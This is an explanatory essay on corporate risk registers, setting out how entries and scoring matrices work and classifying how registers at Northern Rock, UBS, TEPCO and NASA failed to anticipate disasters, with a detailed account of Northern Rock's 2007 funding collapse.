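# Risk registers that missed the disasters their own organizations later suffered

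## What a risk register is and what these organizations used as one

A risk register is a list an organization maintains of what could go wrong, with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a response for each item. It is meant to show dangers to the people who can pay to reduce them. A register can include the right danger but describe it badly. In October 2010, five months before a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a risk committee at its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), discussed new tsunami research as a threat to plant utilization and costs, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012).

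Three other organizations left enough records to compare with TEPCO. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered a run by its depositors in September 2007. UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on American mortgage securities. NASA, the American space agency, lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with both crews. These organizations gave their records different names, but the term "risk register" fits any record that serves the same purpose.

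### What an entry contains

Each entry in a risk register describes a single risk. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for departments, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" and breaks each risk into a cause, an event and a consequence. In one of its examples, poor management of the relationship with a supplier is the cause, a failure to plan for the supplier's collapse is the event, and the loss of a service is the consequence. Entries that state only a consequence, or only the reverse of an objective, such as "failure to deliver the programme", don't identify anything to prevent, and the guidance warns against both.

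Under this definition, a risk is whatever threatens an objective, so the kinds of harm people write down depend on the objectives they have in mind when they fill in the form.

Likelihood is a judgement of how probable the event is. Some organizations express it as a frequency or a percentage, but many use a short scale of words or numbers, so the rating depends heavily on how each step is defined. In TEPCO's nuclear division, "high" meant that the event would happen within three years and "low" that it would happen only in very exceptional cases. Everything in between was "medium", so a once-in-ten-years event could get the same rating as a once-in-a-century one.

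Impact is how bad the event would be, in money, injuries, legal trouble, environmental damage or a mix of these. Under the UK guidance, departments should score the worst credible case. That is sensible, but someone has to make the hard decision about what counts as credible before scoring starts.

The owner is the manager who answers for the risk. A control is a measure that should make the risk less likely or less harmful, such as a second supplier, a sea wall or a cap on how much of one asset a trader may hold. Residual risk is the risk that people judge to remain after taking the controls into account. O'Reilly's *The Risk Register*, an extract from a risk management textbook, describes residual likelihood and impact as the values "when the controls are working".

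Suppose a department scores a supplier's collapse at 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 for impact, then counts a standby supplier as a control that cuts the impact to 2. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a score of 20 before the control and a residual score of 8 after it. The residual score holds only if the standby supplier can take over. If the same shock brings down both firms, the score is back to 20, and directors who see only residual scores will have had no warning.

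An organization then compares the residual risk with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to bear. It can add controls, share the risk through a contract, or give up the activity. It can also knowingly live with the risk, which is then called an accepted risk.

### Ranking entries on a matrix

Most registers hold more entries than anyone can act on at once, so organizations rank the entries. They usually use a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. On a five-by-five matrix, each entry gets a score from 1 to 5 on each side, and the product of the two scores sets its priority.

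Suppose an organization's managers think a flood that would destroy their only site is very unlikely but as bad as anything could be. They score it 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and multiply these to get 5. Their booking system breaks down about once a year and loses them some business each time, so they score it 3 × 3 = 9. The booking system now ranks above the flood. Reassessing the flood's impact can't change this, because a risk with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5, which is lower than even a 2 × 3 risk.

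A defender of the matrix could reply that rare events ought to rank low. Expected loss is probability times size, after all, and the matrix multiplies too. But the scores are neither probabilities nor sums of money. They are labels for bands, and each band is often many times larger than the one below it. Suppose that every step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase:

- Likelihood 3 means once a year, and likelihood 1 means once in a hundred years.
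- Impact 3 means a loss of $1 million, and impact 5 means a loss of $100 million.

The booking system then costs $1 million a year on average. The flood costs $100 million once every 100 years, which also averages $1 million a year. The two risks are equal on the defender's own measure, but the matrix still scores them 9 and 5. Expected loss also doesn't reflect that the organization can pay $1 million every year but may not survive a single bill for $100 million.

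Some practitioners try to fix the formula by adding the impact score a second time. In this example, the flood would still rank below the booking system, with a score of 10 against 12. Reviewing every high-impact entry separately, whatever its likelihood, is more reliable. TEPCO's procedure included such a step, and its risk map was a three-by-three grid. However, reviewers still depend on the impact estimated by whoever wrote the entry.

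### From the working unit to the board

Entries normally begin with the people who do the work. UK government guidance divides responsibility for risk into "three lines". In the first, managers own the risks of their activities and operate the controls. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance monitor this work. In the third, internal auditors examine the work of the other two. The board of directors sees only the principal risks, those that could seriously damage the organization's performance or reputation. Because some dangers develop too fast to wait for the next scheduled report, the government also recommends agreed triggers for bringing urgent matters to the board early.

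In 2010, before the accident, TEPCO published an outline of how it handled risks. Risk managers in head-office departments, local offices and group companies handled their own units' risks. A Risk Management Committee, chaired by the company's president, assessed the risks that could do particularly serious harm to the business, and its conclusions went into the annual management plans. The board of directors was the level above the committee.

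TEPCO described the process more fully after the accident. Each unit used a risk management table to list the factors that could hamper "management and business goals", then placed them on a risk map by impact and likelihood. A secretariat merged the units' maps into one map for each division, picked out the high-impact scenarios, and reviewed how the units were assessing and controlling them. The remaining scenarios formed a company-wide list of important risks. When the committee met in February 2011, the month before the tsunami, that list held 37 risks drawn from about 1,700 scenarios.

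Some filtering of this kind is unavoidable, as no board could discuss 1,700 scenarios. As a result, senior people usually see only a short description and two scores that somebody several levels below them chose. A mistake made at that level stays in the entry as it is passed up unless a reviewer goes back to the evidence. TEPCO had risk owners, scores, a process for escalating risks and periodic internal audits, which is most of what the UK guidance recommends. An outsider who checked only that these parts existed would have found little to criticize.

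### Stress tests and value at risk

Banks keep ordinary registers too, but for their largest financial risks they rely heavily on two calculations.

A stress test calculates what would happen to an organization in a specified bad scenario. A mortgage bank might assume that house prices fall by 30% and unemployment doubles, work out how many borrowers would stop paying, and compare the losses with its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs them. The test doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is, which is an advantage for events too rare to have good statistics. But it covers only the scenarios somebody chose to run, so choosing a scenario serves the same purpose as adding a risk to a register.

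Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a set period. More exactly, if L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount v for which the probability that L exceeds v is no more than 1%. A bank whose one-day 99% VaR is $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Analysts usually estimate VaR from past prices, based on how widely each holding's price swings and how closely the holdings move together. A trading desk that reaches its VaR limit, the highest VaR it is allowed, has to shrink its positions or ask for a higher limit.

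A 99% VaR marks the point where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but it doesn't measure how bad they get. For example, a position might have a 99.5% chance of earning a little money and a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion. Its 99% VaR would show no loss, because that loss falls within the 1% of outcomes the measure leaves out. The calculation is correct, but a manager who treated the result as the worst case would overlook the possible $1 billion loss.

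### The equivalents in the four main cases

| Organization and disaster | What did the register's job | What corresponds to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, depositor run, 2007 | Stress tests and risk reports to the board | A scenario in a stress test |
| UBS, mortgage write-downs, 2007–2008 | Value-at-risk limits and stress tests | A portfolio with its estimated loss and its limit |
| TEPCO, Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Risk management tables and risk maps | A risk scenario with an impact and a likelihood |
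| NASA, Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) | The Critical Items List and hazard reports | A part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, or a dangerous condition with its causes and controls |

Of these documents, TEPCO's tables and maps most resemble a corporate risk register. UBS's VaR figures resemble one least, because they don't explain what might happen or why, but the bank used them and its stress tests for the same purpose. In *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of its investigation, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS relied primarily on VaR and stress tests to control market risk in the positions at issue, and that stress testing was the top executives' main risk management instrument.

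### How outsiders learn what was in the records

Organizations usually keep their risk registers confidential because a frank entry can help a competitor, alarm customers or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Most of what outsiders know about failed registers therefore comes from inquiries, courts and the organizations' own reports, nearly all written by people who already knew about the disaster.

At UBS, such evidence passed through several organizations before reaching the public. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* describes how the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared a report for the regulator with help from two law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. Shareholders and the public received only a sixteen-page summary. Another accounting firm, KPMG, judged that the summary fairly reflected the information in the longer report, but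 this doesn't establish that either document is accurate. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission then made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's conclusions in all relevant respects. That makes the conclusions considerably more credible, though the commission based its investigation partly on the bank's report, and its detailed findings remain "strictly confidential".

An organization's description of its own safety system can also be wrong. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's first briefings described an agency where any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that this description "did not reflect reality".

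TEPCO's account of its risk process needs similar care, because the company wrote it partly to answer its critics. TEPCO maintains that the employees who dealt with the tsunami forecasts could not have imagined a wave as large as the one that came. Japan's parliamentary inquiry was more critical, and the International House of Japan (2026) quotes the inquiry's phrase "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". The company's admissions against its own interest, including those about how its committee framed the tsunami research, are more reliable than its explanations of why nobody acted.

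## Four ways a register can miss a disaster

An organization can suffer a disaster already listed in its risk register. Suppose a company's only warehouse stands beside a river, and a flood destroys it. The company's register could have failed in four ways.

| Failure | Question that decides it | What the register might have contained | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Was there an entry for this event? | Nothing about floods | Northern Rock |
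| Underscored | Was its score near what the available evidence supported? | A once-in-1,000-years flood, though the river had reached the site three times in a century | UBS |
| Misclassified | Did it describe the kind of harm that occurred? | A flood that would close the access road and cost two days' trade | TEPCO |
| Unmitigated | Did an adequate control follow? | A likely and ruinous flood, with a wall proposed but never built | NASA |

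Northern Rock's tests did not include a closure of the markets it borrowed from. UBS's measures showed almost no risk in a very large holding of mortgage securities. TEPCO's risk committee treated tsunami research as a matter of cost. NASA kept flying despite dangers it had already recorded.

If the register had no entry for the disaster, there is nothing more to examine. Otherwise, each of the remaining questions needs its own answer, and two of them depend on terms that need to be defined.

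"Near" allows for the fact that competent people can differ by a step on a five-point scale, so an entry counts as underscored only if a score that fitted the evidence would have changed what the organization did. A control is "adequate" if it matches the entry, as when a company expects a two-metre flood and builds a two-metre wall. If a four-metre flood then comes over the top, the fault lies in the score, provided there was evidence of higher floods. If the builders left a gap in the wall, the risk was unmitigated.

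A misclassified entry is easy to confuse with an underscored one because it usually has a low score too. Correcting the harm described and rescoring the entry distinguishes the two. An entry that describes two days' lost trade may deserve a 2 for impact, but anyone would give it a 5 once it describes the loss of the warehouse.

Some risks go unmitigated because an organization accepted them, which isn't always a mistake. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry guide to surprising accidents, gives the example of parachutists, who mostly understand the danger in detail and jump anyway. If 100 organizations each accept a risk with a 1% chance of happening in a year, on average one will suffer the event each year, even if all 100 decided sensibly. A disaster alone therefore doesn't prove that the decision was bad. It also matters whether the people who accepted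 the risk had the real evidence and whether they were the ones in danger.

### Why the remedies differ

A workshop where staff think up new dangers might help if nobody at the company had considered a flood, but it would be useless if the register already listed a flood as likely and ruinous and the wall as not yet built. In that case the company needs money, a deadline, and someone with the authority to close the warehouse until the wall is finished.

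When a risk has been scored too low, someone needs to review the evidence again, preferably not the person who chose the original score. A misclassified risk needs a different owner. For example, the manager responsible for road access may handle a road closure well but have no say over where the company keeps its stock.

A register's miss can be a failure of imagination only if the register has no entry for the disaster, and even then somebody may have thought of the event and left it out. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, found failures "in imagination, policy, capabilities, and management", only some of which more imaginative analysts could have fixed.

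### How specific an entry has to be

A bank's register might list "liquidity risk", the danger of running out of cash to pay what the bank owes, without specifying the kind of funding crisis. A payment system might break down for a day, or every large lender might refuse to renew its loans for three months. An agreement to borrow from another bank would solve the first problem but probably not the second, when the other bank would be short of cash too.

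Demanding too much detail causes the opposite problem. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig suffered a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas, in the Gulf of Mexico. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that a blowout is an obvious event to include in a risk analysis. But this accident combined misread pressure tests, fluid entering the well unnoticed, a system that couldn't divert the gas, and a cutting valve that failed to seal the well. If an entry had to describe the exact combination of failures, almost every disaster would count as missing from the register.

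A workable rule is that an entry covers an event if someone could have used it to choose and test a control against that event. "Every large lender refuses to renew its loans for three months" passes, because a bank with £10 billion to repay in that period and £2 billion in cash can work out that it would be £8 billion short. "Liquidity risk" is too vague for that calculation, so a three-month refusal by lenders would count as absent from a register that listed only "liquidity risk". "Blowout" passes for the cutting valve, because the valve has to seal the well whatever mistakes let the gas in.

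People who know the outcome can still stretch a vague entry to cover the disaster, or read the entry too narrowly. The controls the organization listed beside the entry are a useful check because they date from before the disaster. If the only control against "liquidity risk" was a one-day overdraft, the people who wrote the entry had a brief shortage in mind.

Very narrow entries also distort the scores. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year and could happen in 100 equally likely ways. A register with a separate entry for each way would list 100 risks of 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer might dismiss every one as negligible. Scoring each site separately has the same effect. The association calculates that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one oil installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across 100 installations.

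### When one disaster shows several failures

Different parts of an organization can fail in different ways before the same accident. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association describes a platform where workers noticed salty water seeping from a valve. A team assessed the risk and decided the valve could wait until a later maintenance shutdown. The team didn't know that hot, salty water can crack the type of bolt that held the valve together, although specialists elsewhere in the company knew this well. Two of four bolts had already broken in the same way on that platform. The bolts on the leaking valve then fractured, releasing oil and gas.

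The team scored the risk too low, describing the seepage as having no potential to cause a major accident. The company's wider failure is closest to an unmitigated risk. Some of its people understood the danger, but it had no routine for bringing their knowledge into such assessments.

Each label should apply to a particular record on a particular date, so one accident can have several labels. "The team's assessment was underscored" is a clear finding, unlike "the accident was underscored." Labeling each record also makes the remedies easier to see. Having a materials specialist check the team's work would have helped more than telling the team to be more pessimistic.

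### Turner's lost information

The British sociologist Barry Turner reached a similar view of disasters by studying public inquiries. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up unnoticed. *Barry Turner*, a journal article about his work, lists his reasons why people miss these events. They may hold rigid beliefs and, for example, ignore complaints from outsiders, or a smaller problem may distract them from a larger one. They may also struggle to handle information in complex situations, rely on out-of-date precautions, or be reluctant to fear the worst.

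Turner also sorted the information that could have prevented a disaster into four categories, which Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, summarizes as follows:

- Nobody had the information.
- People had it but didn't fully appreciate it.
- Somebody had it, but nobody combined it with other information in time.
- It was available but had no place in the prevailing way of understanding things.

Tombs applied these categories to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in July 1988. Operators on the platform didn't know that a relief valve was missing from one of the pumps, because those who knew didn't tell them at the evening shift change. Four months before the explosion, a memo had described the platform's fire defences as useless, which Tombs counts as information that people had but didn't fully appreciate. He argues that managers discounted warnings largely because they came from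 workers and trade unions. The memo fits this explanation poorly, since its author was the operating company's facilities engineering manager. Tombs was writing before the public inquiry had reported, and relied partly on newspaper accounts of its hearings.

Turner's categories cover information anywhere in an organization, while the four register failures concern only what people wrote down. When an entry is absent, Turner's categories help show whether anyone knew of the danger. If someone did, asking more people would have been enough; otherwise, the organization needed new research.

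Information that doesn't fit the prevailing understanding is harder to deal with than a misclassified hazard, which the organization only has to move to a category it already has. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, specialists believed until about 1960 that natural gas couldn't explode in the open air, because their experiments had used too little gas. A competent reviewer at the time would have deleted an entry for such an explosion.

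### Aven's three kinds of black swan

A "black swan" is an extreme event that comes as a surprise. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines the surprise relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs, and distinguishes three kinds of event:

- Unknown unknowns are events that nobody knew could happen, such as the appearance of a new type of virus.
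- Unknown knowns are events that the analysts didn't know about but other people did.
- The remaining kind consists of events that the analysts knew about but judged so improbable that they didn't expect them to happen.

A register has no entry for unknown unknowns, which nobody has identified, or for unknown knowns, which other people know about but the analysts don't. It gives too low a score to events the analysts judged negligible. Aven's distinction between the two kinds of missing entry is useful because only unknown knowns can be found by asking other people. The industry guide, to which he was a key contributor, has a checklist with one item on finding expertise that the analysts lack and another on rechecking events they dismissed as negligible.

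*Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen* (Haugen and Vinnem, 2015) objects to this wide definition and argues for keeping the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns, because wider use can mislead people and lead to poor risk management. That seems right for events judged negligible, since calling one a black swan can make a poor estimate look like bad luck. Aven doesn't treat the label as an excuse, however. *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* (Thekdi and Aven, 2023) says that many events with this label could have been foreseeable, in hindsight.

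Aven's categories don't cover hazards that analysts recorded as the wrong sort of harm. The guide lists the Fukushima disaster among the events judged negligible, but this leaves out that TEPCO treated the tsunami research as a question of cost. His categories also exclude dangers that people scored correctly and then did nothing about. These can destroy an organization too, but they fall outside his subject because they aren't surprises.

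### Roads to Ruin and the causes behind the entries

*Roads to Ruin* (Atkins, Fitzsimmons, Parsons and colleagues, 2011) is the most relevant study of companies. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, commissioned it from a team working at or with Cass Business School in London. Its 18 case studies, which include Northern Rock, cover 23 main events, nearly all from 2000 or later. Six of the firms collapsed, and three of those survived only through a state rescue or something close to nationalization. About twenty chief executives and chairmen lost their jobs at least partly because of the crises.

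The authors looked past the immediate triggers and found seven underlying areas of risk:

- directors who lacked the skills to understand the business or control its executives
- boards that paid less attention to risks than to rewards
- poor leadership on ethics and culture
- important information that didn't reach the people who needed it
- excessive complexity
- badly designed incentives
- a "glass ceiling" that kept risk managers and internal auditors from reporting on dangers created by their superiors.

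These are reasons why registers fail, so the same area can lead to different kinds of failure. For six months, middle managers at Airbus hid from senior managers that sections of the A380 airliner didn't fit together. Atkins and colleagues also call such facts "unknown knowns", but they use the term for things known inside an organization and hidden from its leaders. At Shell, by contrast, internal auditors twice warned that bonuses linked to oil reserves could encourage staff to inflate the figures. The company later admitted overstating its reserves by about 23%. It's unclear whether the bonuses caused this, but Shell abolished them only after the scandal, so the risk had gone unmitigated.

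The study also shows that a risk can be missing from a register because someone is hiding it, rather than because nobody imagined it. Executives at Independent Insurance, a British insurer, concealed its losses with secret side letters that cancelled the protection it appeared to have bought. They were very unlikely to list their own fraud in a register.

The authors conclude that most of the seven areas are beyond the reach of current risk analysis techniques. The cases support the idea that these weaknesses can contribute to a crisis, but they can't show how much they raise the chance of one, because the authors chose companies that had already had a crisis. Some of the evidence is also thin, because the authors often infer what a board failed to discuss from what the company did later. They acknowledge this with words such as "seems" and "suggests".

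### When the register was sound

An organization can answer yes to all four questions and still handle the event badly. The US House select committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina called the 2005 disaster "primarily a failure of initiative", in contrast to the failure of imagination before the September 11 attacks, but added that the two kinds of failure were connected.

Whether the register or the response failed depends on whether the listed controls could have worked. Suppose a city's register lists an evacuation plan as its control against a hurricane. If the plan needs 500 buses and the city has 100, the register was wrong before the storm arrived, because the plan could not have worked. If the city has enough buses but officials send them too late, the register was sound and the response failed.

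A good response can also limit the damage from a danger a company may have overlooked. When Coca-Cola launched Dasani bottled water in Britain, critics could present it as processed tap water sold as something like spring water. Atkins and colleagues wonder whether Coca-Cola had considered this beforehand. The company abandoned the launch within 24 hours of running into trouble, and they credit that speed to lessons from an earlier crisis in Belgium.

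## When the event is missing from the scenarios, as at Northern Rock

Northern Rock began as a building society, a savings and mortgage institution owned by its members, and became a bank listed on the stock market in 1997. It still lent almost entirely against British homes, but its sources of funding changed, as Shin (2009) describes in *Reflections on Northern Rock*. Between June 1998 and June 2007, the bank's assets grew from £17.4 billion to £113.5 billion, while retail deposits, the savings of ordinary customers, grew only from £10.4 billion to about £24 billion. Deposits fell from 60% to 23% of its funding over that period. By the end, about three-quarters of its funding came from wholesale markets, where the lenders are other banks, insurers and investment funds.

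### How the bank paid for its mortgages

Securitization supplied the most funding, £45.7 billion by June 2007. Northern Rock assigned a block of mortgages to a trust called Granite, and a linked company sold notes to investors. The proceeds went to Northern Rock, which could lend them again. Homeowners' monthly payments covered the interest on the notes and repaid them over several years.

Covered bonds, which are long-term debts backed by mortgages the bank has set aside for the purpose, brought in another £8.1 billion. The remaining £26.7 billion was ordinary wholesale borrowing, much of it for short periods. The bank's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told Parliament that about half of its wholesale borrowing fell due within a year, according to Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock?*

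A mortgage can run for 25 years, so the bank had to replace the debt behind each loan many times. It also had to replace some of its securitized notes. During 2006 it repaid £7.1 billion of the £31.1 billion in notes outstanding at the end of 2005. Homeowners who moved or remortgaged supplied some of that cash, but Milne and Wood think much of it had to come from selling new notes. Northern Rock sold its notes in a few large issues a year, usually in January, May and September, so if the market was closed in any of those months, the bank would lose billions in funding at once.

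Other British lenders used wholesale markets too, but less heavily. At the end of 2006, deposits equalled 31% of Northern Rock's loans, compared with 74% at Lloyds TSB and 77% at Nationwide, a building society.

### A balance sheet with sound loans and no cash

The bank in this example is about the size of Northern Rock and borrows in roughly the same proportions, but the cash figure is invented.

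| What the bank owns | £ billion | Where the money came from | £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 95 | Retail deposits | 23 |
| Cash and securities it can sell at once | 5 | Securitized notes | 45 |
| | | Covered bonds | 8 |
| | | Other wholesale borrowing | 22 |
| | | Shareholders' capital | 2 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Suppose that £2 billion of the other wholesale borrowing falls due each month, and that the bank has promised £1 billion a month in new mortgages. Normally it borrows £3 billion a month to cover both, so its cash stays at £5 billion. Then lenders stop lending to it, although every homeowner keeps paying on time. After one month the bank has £2 billion left, after two it is £1 billion short, and after three it is £4 billion short.

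Even if the bank turns away all new borrowers from the first day, it still runs out of cash in the third month. It could sell mortgages, but buyers who know it is desperate will demand a discount. At a 10% discount, it has to sell about £4.4 billion of mortgages to raise £4 billion, and the loss uses up more than a fifth of its capital. Selling £20 billion on those terms would leave it with no capital. Bruni and Llewellyn (2009), in *The Failure of Northern Rock*, make the general point that banks hold so little capital that even a modest discount on a forced sale can make a solvent bank insolvent.

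Depositors can then make things worse, because most can withdraw their money at any time. If depositors in this example withdrew a fifth of their money within a week, the bank would need another £4.6 billion, almost as much as the cash it started with.

### From 9 August to the run

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it was closing three funds that held assets backed by American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Short-term lending between financial institutions nearly stopped that day. Northern Rock had almost no subprime loans, but it borrowed from the same lenders as the institutions that did. Its managers told its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), about the problem on 13 August, and the Bank of England knew the next day.

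For a month the bank and the authorities looked privately for a solution, including a takeover. By 10 September they had given up on finding a buyer. Time was short because Northern Rock had no wholesale funding in place beyond 17 September. It planned to sell about £5 billion of Granite notes that day, but investors bought none.

The BBC broke the news of the Bank of England's emergency support for Northern Rock at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, and the official announcement followed at 7 the next morning, according to the *Fifth Report* of the House of Commons Treasury Select Committee, which held an inquiry. Long queues formed outside branches that Friday, and Northern Rock's website later collapsed. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, so customers with more than that had good reason to queue. The queues ended after the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling,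 promised on Monday 17 September to guarantee Northern Rock's existing deposits.

Estimates of the withdrawals vary. A month later the BBC's *Rock risks 'were not foreseeable'* reported more than £2 billion, and Bruni and Llewellyn give about £3 billion. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the most detailed of the three, gives just over £4.6 billion, or about a fifth of retail deposits. It adds that after the guarantee, customers withdrew a further £4.4 billion between 18 September and the end of the month.

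Wholesale lenders had started withdrawing money earlier, and by December they had withdrawn slightly more than the depositors. Other wholesale borrowing fell from £26.7 billion in June to £11.5 billion in December, as lenders declined to renew loans when they fell due. By then Northern Rock owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion. The government nationalized it in February 2008.

Economists disagree about how far securitization was to blame. Shin thinks the securitized notes played little direct part, because the amount outstanding fell only from £45.7 billion to £43.1 billion over the same six months. Milne and Wood emphasize the constant need to sell new notes. The two accounts are compatible, because investors couldn't demand early repayment of notes they already held, but Northern Rock was relying on selling more. Shin accepts that the failed September issue deprived it of cash. A stress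 test that counted only the funding lenders could withdraw would have missed the £5 billion that Northern Rock expected to raise but didn't.

### What the stress tests covered

When the bank's leaders gave evidence to the committee in October 2007, Applegarth said they had planned for a 40% fall in house prices but not for losing the ability to borrow, the BBC reported. "What wasn't stress-tested was the event deemed implausible," he said, meaning that markets around the world would freeze overnight. He added that no test had covered a rapid and long-lasting closure of those markets.

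Sir Derek Wanless, a non-executive director, told the committee that Northern Rock had been working through 20 scenarios approved by the board. Fifteen involved liquidity risk, and two of those included particular trouble with securitization, but none matched what happened in August.

The severe house-price scenario mainly tested whether the bank could absorb losses from homeowners who stopped paying. A bank can pass that test and still run out of cash. The two dangers are hard to separate, because if British house prices had fallen by 40%, investors would probably have stopped buying notes backed by British mortgages. Applegarth's answer suggests that the bank planned for the fall in prices but not for the investors' reaction, in which case its most dramatic scenario was less severe than it seemed.

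The length of a crisis mattered as much as its severity. The bank's chairman, Matt Ridley, told the committee that funding had also dried up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Northern Rock had coped well. But that shortage lasted only days. Liquidity rules similarly required British banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through the first week of a crisis. With £5 billion in cash, the bank in the example could easily survive a week but would still fail in the second month.

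### Funding sources that closed together

Northern Rock relied on having many places to borrow from. Its 2006 annual report, which Shin quotes, described "increasing diversification" of its investors. The bank raised £3.2 billion of medium-term funds that year from the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, including its first Australian issue.

Borrowing in several markets helps if one group of lenders stops lending while the others continue. Suppose a bank borrows in three markets, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of closing in a given year. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000, and a board might reasonably leave that out of its scenarios. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 50 chance each year of a shock that makes lenders everywhere hoard cash. The chance of losing all three markets is then at least 1 in 50, which is 160 times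 as high. Adding a fourth market doesn't help if the same shock closes it too.

Applegarth's evidence suggests that the bank relied on the more comfortable calculation. The committee asked why the bank had bought so little standby credit, a right to borrow later that a bank pays for in advance. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, had drawn $11.5 billion from such arrangements on 17 August. Applegarth replied that Northern Rock's arrangements were smaller because its funding was more diversified. Standby credit does not guarantee survival, since Countrywide later failed, but it would have been most useful to Northern Rock when diversification gave little protection.

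The board also believed, mistakenly, that good mortgages would protect the bank. Its borrowers were less than half as likely as the industry average to be behind on their payments, and the board expected nervous lenders to prefer a bank like that to one with subprime loans. Shin's explanation of the freeze shows why they didn't. A lender that has lost money elsewhere has less capital, so it prudently cuts its lending to match, and some of the loans it declines to renew will be to sound borrowers. The effect on a borrower that can't replace the funding is a run.

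Northern Rock was especially exposed because it had £58 of assets for every £1 of common equity, the stake held by its voting shareholders. If lenders want a borrower's own stake to be at least 2% of its assets, the borrower can hold £50 of assets for each £1 of equity. If they raise the requirement to 4%, it can hold only £25, and has to find new capital or get rid of half its assets. Shin takes this arithmetic from loans secured on traded securities, which weren't Northern Rock's main way of borrowing, so the example illustrates the pressure on the bank but doesn't measure it.

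### The directors' defence and the committee's answer

Ridley told the committee that the bank had suffered a "completely unprecedented and unpredictable closure of the world credit markets" and maintained that its business model was good. Wanless thought the stress tests had been sufficient because nothing in May had indicated that markets would close as they did, according to Attwood's *Editor's letter*. Applegarth had said on the day the run began that he had "yet to meet someone who did" see it coming, according to Retail Banker International's *Northern Rock extinguishes itself*.

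Some of this is fair. Bruni and Llewellyn criticize the bank's strategy but agree that nobody predicted such a sudden and widespread loss of liquidity. Willem Buiter, an economist who criticized the FSA's stress testing before the same committee, said that the bank's funding markets had never all closed at once before.

Ridley also argued that most of the bank's borrowing was long-term and lasted longer than its average mortgage. That is a weaker defence, because an average doesn't show how much debt falls due next month. The bank in the example gets into trouble because £6 billion of its debt matures over three months, however long the rest of its borrowing lasts.

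In January 2008 the Treasury Select Committee held the directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties. It described their business model as reckless and "excessively reliant on wholesale funding", though it also blamed the FSA for failing in its duty as supervisor.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because the directors were defending their failure to predict August 2007 and the committee was criticizing their choice to depend on markets staying open. That choice would have been dangerous whenever a long closure came. The bank could have tested for a closure without predicting one or deciding what might cause it, by listing its debts by due date and working out how long its cash would last if lenders stopped renewing them. Milne and Wood argue that managers should have known, even before 2007, that trouble selling securitized notes would cause serious liquidity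 problems.

The committee has the better argument on the stress tests. Its word "reckless" is harder to assess, because that depends on how likely a closure would have seemed to a careful board at the time and how much it would have cost to prepare for one. When the committee asked Applegarth whether he could have done anything to reduce the fundamental risk of the business model, he said no. But he could have slowed the bank's growth, attracted more deposits or bought more standby credit, though each would probably have reduced its profits.

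### In what sense the event was absent

Northern Rock's managers had publicly announced their strategy of relying on wholesale lenders, as Mayes and Wood point out in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*. The general danger of running short of funds also appeared in fifteen of the bank's scenarios. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the scenarios really omitted the closure, or whether the bank had considered it and scored the risk too low.

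Applegarth's phrase "deemed implausible" is the best evidence that the risk was scored too low, because it suggests that somebody considered a global freeze and gave it a likelihood close to zero. But he said this after the event, and he didn't say who made the judgement or when. By Wanless's account, a reviewer who read all 20 scenarios in the summer of 2007 would have found no estimate for a general closure, and so no score to correct.

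The two scenarios with securitization trouble don't count as entries for what happened, because they would have led the board to the wrong control. A bank that can't sell securitized notes but can still borrow elsewhere will do so, and Northern Rock couldn't borrow elsewhere in August. The scenarios would have counted if they had pointed to a suitable control against a general closure of funding markets.

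The board's approved scenarios therefore included several parts of the event, but not the whole event. None of them had all the bank's wholesale markets closing at once and staying closed for months. The bank could have built such a scenario by combining the funding problems it had already listed and making them last longer.

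## When a large exposure is scored as almost no risk, as at UBS

UBS had measured the mortgage securities that caused its losses and put their risk close to zero, whereas Northern Rock had no scenario at all for the event that ruined it. Before the crisis, the Swiss bank held about $50 billion of the securities that lost the most. Write-downs on those alone reached $21.7 billion by the middle of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. In April that year, AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008) put the bank's total write-downs at $37.4 billion in nine months, the most that any bank had reported. The Swiss government had to put 6 billion francs into UBS that October.

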